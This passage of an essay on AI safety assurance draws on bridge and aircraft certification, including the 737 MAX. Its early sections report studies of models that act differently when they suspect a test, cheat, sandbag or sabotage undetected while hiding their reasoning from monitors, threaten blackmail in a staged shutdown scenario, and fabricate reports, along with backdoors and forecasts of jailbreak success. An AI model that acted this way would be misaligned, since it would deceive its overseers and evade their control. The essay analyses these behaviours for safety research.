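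An OpenAI study published in November 2026 found that six models were worse at respecting warnings in tests than in real use, although one would expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, whose results Infobae reports, compared test runs with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models did worse in the test by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning identified the situation as a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

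Success depended most on what a model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. The second group presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the real cases only roughly matched the test and that six models is a small sample.

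An informal experiment suggests otherwise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a set-up that tempts a model to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when it was told at the start that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with weak scoring, although it had cheated very little in most of the set-ups designed to catch cheating. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

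If both results hold up, a developer can't assume that models behave a little worse in use than in tests, or a little better, and correct for it. The developer could instead count only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion. At the highest rate of suspicion in OpenAI's study, that would leave 1,630 of 10,000 clean tests and raise the limit from 0.03 to about 0.18 per cent. But a model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 and noted that the model did not always express it.

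If a model reliably recognised tests and behaved well only in them, running more tests would not expose it. None of these studies found such a model, and the failures in OpenAI's study look more like misunderstanding than deceit. But a clean test record could not rule out this behaviour, and the newest commercial models are the best at telling tests from real use.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

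The rule of three wastes information from a test because it counts only whether the model failed, not how close it came. We learn much more from a refusal if we also know that the model had a one in 500 chance of complying.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, first estimate the probability that each test request will produce a harmful answer. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, without waiting for the sentence to appear. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

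Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10^−6 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for 10,000 and 1.8 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the harmful answer, far higher than any test had found. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect this pattern. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

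One study tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with another model writing up to 100,000 requests for each. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

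In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of calculating the probability of one sentence. In 75 per cent of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would get a useful answer more than half the time. They also found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across many requests could be high even when no single request worked reliably, so a persistent attacker may still succeed.

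Sampling whole answers takes a lot of compute, but Angell and colleagues have since found a way to estimate small probabilities with less. They alter a model's activations to make it less safe, collect its answers, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered model. An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

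This is the best answer to the argument from sheer numbers. A developer doesn't need a billion clean tests if the risk grows predictably. But the forecast depends on the pattern continuing, and Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They expect the method to work at that scale, but generating enough requests to check would be too expensive.

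They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. So their forecasts do not reduce q, the share of use that the tests left out.

### Evidence from real use

A company can reduce q by releasing a model in stages. If it first gives the model to users who account for 1 per cent of a billion daily uses, it gets 10 million real cases a day. One day without a failure would put the limit at 3 in 10 million for that kind of use, and there would be no artificial test for the model to recognise. Jones and colleagues suggest small trials like this, followed by monitoring to update the forecast as use grows. According to Infobae, one of OpenAI's three ways of measuring alignment is to observe its models during training and use, including use by its own staff.

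All this depends on noticing failures, which OpenAI did not do in its small trial of the GPT-4o update. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a good record can end suddenly. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

Real use also exposes people to whatever goes wrong. That may be acceptable with a fault like flattery, since a company can withdraw the update. Bloomfield and Rushby consider learning by doing appropriate for new technologies where some failures are tolerable, but not where a failure would be irreversible or have grave consequences for society. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the company's monitoring may detect it, but that person will still have the instructions after the company withdraws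 the model.

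## Can a model be inspected or proved safe?

Developers who need more confidence than tests can give could examine the numbers inside the model as it works, or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The most ambitious option is a mathematical proof, which could cover inputs that nobody thought of testing.

### Finding concepts in the activations

Anyone with a model's weights can record every activation, but looking at one neuron at a time reveals little because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons.

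For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Their activations are the coordinates of a point on a page, and each concept is an arrow from the centre, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the point lies on that concept's arrow, so the rest of the network can distinguish the three. But if one arrow lies along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, so the neuron by itself doesn't represent any single one.

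To recover the arrows, researchers train a second network to rebuild the first one's activity from a large stock of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time:

activity = strength 1 × feature 1 + strength 2 × feature 2 + … + error

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million features to stand in for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They labelled a feature by looking at the passages that activated it, then traced how the features affected one another as the model produced a particular answer. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a set of connected parts that produces a behaviour.

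For example, Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The circuit led from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin, and a shortcut led directly from Dallas to Austin. The researchers had found this circuit in the stand-in network, so they checked it in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

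Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. That share is their own rough judgment, and the examples they published are successes. By design, the method also leaves an error term that nobody can interpret, and its stand-in network copies Claude's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, without explaining them.

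### Words that a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a cheaper method to look for patterns that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, now or later. A small change to the activations in a middle layer changes the final layer roughly in proportion, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The researchers averaged this matrix over many positions in 1,000 passages:

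J = average of (change in final layer ÷ change in middle layer)

Multiplying a middle layer's activations by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out patterns that tend to lead to a word, even if the model doesn't use it in this passage. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and they call the part of the activity it describes the J-space.

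When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

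Swapping the pattern for "spider" worked only in earlier layers than swapping the pattern for "8" did. This suggests that Claude works out the animal before the number of legs, and that the effect isn't simply due to the spider pattern containing some of the pattern for "8".

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Yet when researchers removed its most active contents, Claude could do almost no multi-step reasoning, though it still wrote fluently and found facts in passages. The share of activity a method describes is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour it explains.

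The method has already exposed things that Claude did not write. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a staged scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This is some evidence against Leike's view that recognising tests explains only a small part of the improvement in Claude's behaviour. But suppressing the patterns could also have disrupted something else, and one scenario can't show how much of the improvement depends on recognising tests.

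Another experiment suggests that the J-space affects honesty. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work to ask for one. They then asked it, without interruptions, to report on work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. When they removed the J-space patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22.

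Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there as Claude read a Spanish passage, it called the language French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It could also break lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in the J-space, though the numbers appeared if someone asked for the line's length.

This matters for safety because training might reinforce a harmful behaviour until it no longer passes through the J-space either. The lens also handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that need a closer look, but do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

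### Circuits that fail a further test

A circuit can pass the usual test without explaining how a model does a particular task. Researchers check that removing the circuit harms performance, but removing parts the model needs for every task would do that too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a task's circuit stays the same from one example to the next, and whether it is specific to that task. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five open models with 2 to 4 billion weights.

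Circuits built from large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, were consistent from one example of a task to the next. With one of the two methods used to find circuits, the components that recurred across a task's examples typically made up 89 per cent of the circuit for any one example. But these circuits were barely specific to their tasks, since disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks but much less consistent. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 4 per cent of any one example's circuit.

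The two methods also differed in which components they assigned to a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both, divided by the number in at least one. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that one method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A safety inspector would therefore need to know that a finding did not depend on the method used. The models studied are small, and Li and Subramani have only preliminary evidence that circuits made of features, like those in Claude, have similar problems.

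Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team on this kind of interpretability, once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he instead favoured a mix of methods that each add some confidence. He had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that look for one chosen thing in a model's activations, such as signs that the model recognises a test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains that his team now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete safety problems in today's models. He points to Anthropic's work on how Claude recognises tests, where a simple way of altering activations worked better than complex ones.

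Nanda's approach makes sense for finding faults. An inspector who finds a pattern for deception, and confirms that it changes what the model does, has learned something useful without understanding the rest of the model. The approach helps much less in showing that a model has no such fault. As with red-teaming, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because nobody yet knows how much of the relevant activity the method would have revealed.

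### Reading the written reasoning

Much of what investigators know about the 2026 incidents comes from models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. This includes the evidence that agents attacking Hugging Face recognised the attack as unethical.

Hard thinking should show up in a model's written reasoning because a standard model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing the next token. To work on a problem for longer, it must write down intermediate results and read them back. A monitor therefore has a good chance of seeing a long and difficult plan, but a model can carry out a simple one without writing anything about it. The model may also learn to leave out anything that would reveal its plan.

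OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors detecting it, and sometimes it could carry out sabotage undetected too. OpenAI found no sign of a code hidden in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

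OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which Astra was told to hide, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its alignment tests. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but some of the drop could have come from Astra revealing less if the flags depended partly on written reasoning. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

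Changes in design could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes anything. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read how a model reached its decisions, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

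### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof would not depend on what a model chose to write. Researchers have proved properties of neural networks for years, and the most familiar one concerns image recognition. Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph, a, as a stop sign. A developer may want to know that no slight change to the pixels will alter the answer:

if every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of a, then class(x) = class(a)

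Testing can't establish this, even for a tiny image. If each of its 784 pixels can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, or about 10^374. A proof can cover all of them at once by calculating the range of values that each part of the network could take.

Suppose a network with two inputs, x and y, answers "stop sign" whenever its score, 2 − max(0, x − y), is positive. If x is within 0.1 of 1 and y is within 0.1 of 0.5, then x − y lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so the score lies between 1.3 and 1.7. A few lines of arithmetic therefore prove that the network answers "stop sign" for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

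Such ranges become less precise as they pass through a large network. If a later layer subtracted x − y from itself, the result would always be 0, but a method that tracked only the range would calculate −0.4 to 0.4. After many layers, the calculated range may be so wide that it includes a wrong answer that no real input produces.

An exact check avoids this, but can take far too long. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, z), which are "off" when z is negative and "on" when z is positive. For any given combination of on and off units, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90. When ε is small, few units switch, so verifiers can rule out most combinations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as networks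 grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Katz and colleagues still verified properties of networks with 300 such units, built for a system to stop drones colliding with other aircraft. Later verifiers can check some image networks with millions of weights, but usually only for small changes to one image at a time. Llama 3.1-405B is thousands of times larger, and its attention layers multiply activations together, which makes the range of values those activations can take harder to calculate.

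The other problem is deciding what to prove, and faster computers would not solve it. The stop-sign property only compares a network's outputs with one another, so it doesn't establish that the answer is right. A network that calls every image a stop sign would satisfy it. The property also has no obvious equivalent for text, where a change as small as adding the word "not" should alter the answer.

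"Does not cause harm" is harder still to specify, because harm happens outside the network. The same command to delete a folder may be useful on one computer and disastrous on another. Before software could check for "no harm", someone would have to define harm and what it means to cause it, and describe how a model's output affects people. No one has written such a specification for a general-purpose assistant.

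### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to tackle both problems. Its co-authors include Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher. It adds a further reason not to rely on testing alone: someone could plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a secret trigger) that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

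The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ideally the verifier produces a proof that covers every input, but it may instead give an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

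The guarantee applies to the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so it may not require proving anything about the AI's billions of weights. Suppose an AI writes a plan for filling a 1,000-litre tank to 900 litres in ten minutes. According to the world model, water may flow in up to 5 litres a minute faster than planned. The tank would then hold at most 950 litres, so a verifier can approve the plan without knowing how the AI produced it.

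But the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. If the pipe can deliver 15 litres a minute more than planned, the level could reach 1,050 litres and the tank would overflow, even though the proof was mathematically correct. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to safety, and to overestimate the possible effects where feasible. That is reasonable for a tank, but for an assistant that advises millions of people, it would mean modelling what they might do with the advice.

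Bloomfield and Rushby think most AI safety plans rely on weak assurance, and they welcome this proposal as an exception. But they complain that it addresses only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system: describing the environment, specifying safety requirements and verifying the system against them. They accept that the other steps may be implicit, but want explicit attention to the ones they consider most difficult and prone to failure, which are finding the hazards, checking that the requirements deal with all of them, and making the overall case for safety. In the tank example, an engineer would have to discover that the pipe could deliver more water, because a verifier that takes the world model as given could not.

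Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but they point to theoretical definitions of both and suggest using several specifications at once or defining harm separately for each setting. Narrower rules are more promising, including some of the red lines that Russell proposed to the US Senate. For example, a rule against a system copying itself to another computer mostly requires a model of computers and networks, which engineers understand much better than they understand society.

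The proposal has led to research, but no frontier model yet has a guarantee of this kind. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared, set up a related programme called Safeguarded AI. The approach is most likely to work first for systems such as a tank or a power grid, where engineers already have good mathematical models and can state what must not happen, neither of which is true of a general-purpose assistant.

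## How are bridges and aircraft certified?

Bridge engineers have good mathematical models and can state what must not happen. A bridge must not collapse, or sag, crack or shake so badly that people can't use it. A limit state is the point at which a structure stops meeting one of these requirements. Engineers design the bridge to stay short of every limit state by a margin they choose in advance.

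### Strength and load

Nobody knows exactly how strong a new bridge will be, because steel and concrete vary from batch to batch. Nobody knows the heaviest load it will ever carry either. Let R be the bridge's strength and S the greatest load during its design life, measured in the same units. The bridge fails if S is greater than R. If R and S are independent and each follows a bell curve, engineers can combine the two uncertainties in a single number, the reliability index:

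β = (mean R − mean S) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here σR and σS are the standard deviations of strength and load, and β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

Suppose the strength averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20, and the load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 17. The average margin is 100 and its standard deviation is √(400 + 289), or about 26.2. β is therefore about 3.8, and the probability of failure is about 7 in 100,000.

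A bridge's probability of failure depends on how precisely engineers know the load, as well as on the bridge's strength. If the standard deviation of the load were 30 instead of 17, β would drop to about 2.8, and the same bridge would be about 40 times as likely to fail.

EN 1990, the European standard on the basis of structural design, recommends a β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures such as offices and housing, the same as in the example. Its 2002 edition recommends 4.3 (a failure probability of about 9 in a million) where a collapse would have very serious consequences, and 3.3 (about 5 in 10,000) for farm buildings that people rarely enter. These are notional figures for comparing designs, not forecasts of how many structures will collapse. The calculation leaves out gross human error, such as a designer forgetting a load.

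Most designers use partial factors instead of calculating β. These factors build the margin into a simpler check. The designer starts with a cautious value for the strength, typically one that only 5 per cent of samples would fall below, and divides it by one factor. The designer then multiplies a cautiously high load by another factor and checks that the reduced strength is at least as great as the increased load.

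In the example, the cautious strength is 167 and the load with a 5 per cent chance of being exceeded is 128. Dividing 167 by 1.18 and multiplying 128 by 1.11 both give about 142, so the bridge just passes. A designer who used those two factors would get a β of about 3.8 without calculating any probabilities. The factors in the Eurocodes differ by material and load. For instance, designers usually multiply a bridge's own weight by 1.35 and divide the strength of concrete by 1.5. The committees that set these factors relied on long experience with older codes as well as reliability calculations.

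### Checkers and inspectors

The calculation is valid only if nobody has made a gross error, so other people have to look for one. Under EN 1990, the amount of checking depends on the consequences of failure. A colleague of the designer checks the design of an ordinary structure, while a separate organisation checks designs in the most serious class. On Britain's main roads, construction cannot start until the road authority has accepted certificates signed by the designer and the checker. Inspectors then test samples of the materials and check that the builders have followed the drawings.

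After a road bridge opens, British engineers normally look it over every two years and examine it from within touching distance about every six. If they find corrosion, or if lorries have become heavier, they can recalculate the safety margin and then strengthen the bridge, limit vehicle weights or close it.

Aircraft structures have similar margins. Designers usually multiply the greatest load they expect in service by 1.5, and the structure has to withstand the result. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) extended this to failures that change the load on the structure, such as a fault in the flight controls. The factor at the moment of failure is 1.5 if the fault is fairly likely, and falls to 1.25 for a fault expected once in a billion hours.

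But an airliner also depends on hydraulics, electronics and software. Software has no strength that engineers can compare with a load, so they need another method.

### From environment to assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby divide that method into eight simplified steps. For an autopilot that holds a chosen altitude, they run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers describe the environment, which includes the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the pilots.
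2. They write the system requirements, which state what effect the autopilot must have on that environment, but not how. It must, for example, keep the aircraft within a certain distance of the chosen altitude.
3. They carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the nose dropping when nobody has commanded it. One method is to take each output in turn and ask what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent.
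4. They write safety requirements, which limit how often each kind of failure may happen and call for backups.
5. They validate the requirements by checking that these deal with every hazard. If they have added a fire extinguisher to protect the electronics, they also have to consider what happens if it fails.
6. They write a specification of how the autopilot will work. Anyone who notices a new hazard while doing this reports it, and the team returns to the earlier steps.
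7. They build the autopilot and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. They present an assurance case, which helps the authority decide whether to allow the system into service.

Validation is harder than verification. In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can in principle be perfect, because engineers compare the product with a written description. Validating the requirements depends on skill and experience, because engineers have no such description of all the hazards in the world. Verification also has to cover parts of the product that aren't in the requirements. If programmers install a library to use one of its functions, they have to show that the others can do no harm.

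The environment comes first because it contains the hazards. A program that moves the tail by two degrees may be harmless in one aircraft and fatal in another. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the FAA therefore certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It examines software as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, rather than certifying it separately. Good programming practice and good metal both matter, but neither is enough to make an aircraft safe.

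### How bad and how often

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to comply with the safety rules, sorts failures by their worst effects. A failure with no effect on safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, has no limit on its probability. The other four classes do:

| Class | Possible effects | Acceptable frequency | Approximate limit per flight hour |
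|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | May happen in the life of each aircraft | 10^−3 |
| Major | Significantly less safety margin, possible injuries | May happen several times across a number of aircraft | 10^−5 |
| Hazardous | Much less safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | May happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet | 10^−7 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | 10^−9 |

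The last figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that all catastrophic system failures together should happen no more than once in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every such failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

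10^−6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^−9 per flight hour

The tenth and the 100 were both rough guesses, but Bloomfield and Rushby reach about the same figure in a different way. All the aircraft of one modern type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. A failure that nobody expects in all that time can't happen much more often than once in a billion hours.

The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, and the FAA does not treat it as a target for the accident rate. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the FAA will not accept that it is extremely improbable just because its calculated probability is within the limit.

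### No single failure

Under the FAA's 2024 rule, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, and it must also not result from any single failure. Engineers therefore have to assume that any one part, however reliable, may fail during a flight, and design the aircraft to survive that failure.

Backups can make a dangerous failure very unlikely. Suppose two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and either is enough to keep the aircraft safe. The chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is 10^−5 × 10^−5, or one in 10 billion. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from something that disables both units, such as a fire or a shared programming mistake, the chance rises to about one in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. To find shared causes, engineers examine equipment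 installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and design or maintenance errors that could affect both units.

A backup is also useless if it failed months ago and nobody noticed. The 2024 rule limits this risk when a hidden failure and one more failure would together be catastrophic. In the FAA's example, the hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, so the second failure must happen no more than about once in a million hours.

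The rule's explicit ban on single failures is fairly new. The previous text, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be extremely improbable. But the FAA had long advised manufacturers, in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), to design aircraft so that no single failure would prevent safe flight and landing or significantly reduce the crew's ability to cope.

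### What the most critical software must pass

Software does not wear out, and two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, so a second copy does not protect against them. Engineers usually cannot find every mistake by testing, either. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible because nobody can list all its possible states. It instead recommends development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous this work has to be.

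The FAA recognises a standard for aircraft software called DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels, from E for software with no effect on safety up to A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the author has to do the checking.

Developers must first plan the work and write down what the software has to do. They break these requirements into more detailed ones that programmers can write code from. Reviewers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Developers must also control every version, so they know which one the evidence applies to.

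Testers write their tests from the requirements, not from the code, and include abnormal inputs. They then measure how much of the code the tests ran. If some of it never ran, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At level A, testers must run every line and also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

For example, suppose a program acts if A is true and either B or C is true. There are eight combinations of true and false, but four well-chosen tests can show that A, B and C each make a difference. With 20 conditions, there are more than a million combinations, but as few as 21 tests may be enough. The compiler, which translates the program for the computer, can also add instructions that nobody can trace to the original code. Level A requires developers to check those too.

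Meeting all 71 objectives gives engineers good reason to believe that the code does what the requirements call for. If the requirements are wrong, the code may pass every test and still be dangerous. Meeting the objectives also does not give the software a failure rate of 10^−9, and DO-178C does not claim that it does.

### Why anyone believes the number

Testing alone can't show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, but Bloomfield and Rushby explain how knowledge of the design makes up for this. Without such knowledge, engineers who have seen a system run for n hours without a failure can give it only an even chance of running for another n. If they have examined its design and construction and are 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without a failure.

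They also do not need confidence in a billion hours on the first day. If a new type of aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to justify that year's flights. A good first year then helps to justify the next, when more aircraft will be flying. The first passengers face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it is still acceptably low.

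This reasoning assumes the future will resemble the past, so a software update or a new kind of route can undermine it. The 95 per cent is also a judgment, and the argument is only as good as the engineers' reasons for that figure.

Certification may get too much credit for aviation's safety record. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025), which draws on interviews with ten experts on aviation safety and AI, cites the scholar John Downer, who instead attributes the record to an enormous number of flight hours and to designs that change very little. One interviewee described manufacturers who spend five years researching, testing and qualifying a component, and then leave it alone unless something goes badly wrong.

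The two explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation depends on both knowledge of the design and accumulated flying hours, and those hours are weaker evidence if the design keeps changing. Both explanations also give manufacturers and regulators a reason to investigate every incident. If an incident reveals a fault, the FAA can order a repair or ground the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

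### Faulty requirements

Bloomfield and Rushby claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, even though the industry relies mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures that do occur to the fifth step, in which engineers check that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards. Mistakes in earlier steps, or in the organisations doing the work, may cause these failures. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months and killed 346 people.

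In 2011, Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. The new engines sat higher and further forward than the old ones. When the nose was already high, they tended to lift it further, so the controls did not feel as the certification rules required. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

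At first, MCAS was meant only for unusually sharp manoeuvres, and it could move the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also removed the requirement for a separate measurement to confirm that the aircraft was manoeuvring sharply. The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the pilot corrected the tail and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could move the tail again five seconds later.

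Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. With that classification, it could rely on a single sensor. (Read literally, the FAA's 1988 guidance advised against even this, but manufacturers did not have to follow it.)

The classification depended on pilots recognising the problem and correcting it within about four seconds. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests had not included a faulty sensor, which would also set off several other warnings and distract the crew. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also got the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

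On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct it enough. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The evening before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail, and landed safely.

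The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for switching off the motor, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, the FAA estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if left uncorrected. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The crew switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail back by hand. After they turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

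MCAS did what its specification required in both crashes, so more thorough testing of the code against that specification would not have helped. Boeing had made its mistakes earlier. It assumed pilots would react faster than they did, and its hazard analysis did not consider how a bad sensor would affect everything else in the cockpit. As a result, Boeing put the failure in the wrong class, and the safety requirements for that class were too weak.

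One detail counts against Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that verification has never been at fault. Boeing intended every MAX to warn the crew when its two angle sensors disagreed, but the display software did not meet that requirement and gave the warning only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, because it could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. It was a smaller cause than the design of MCAS.

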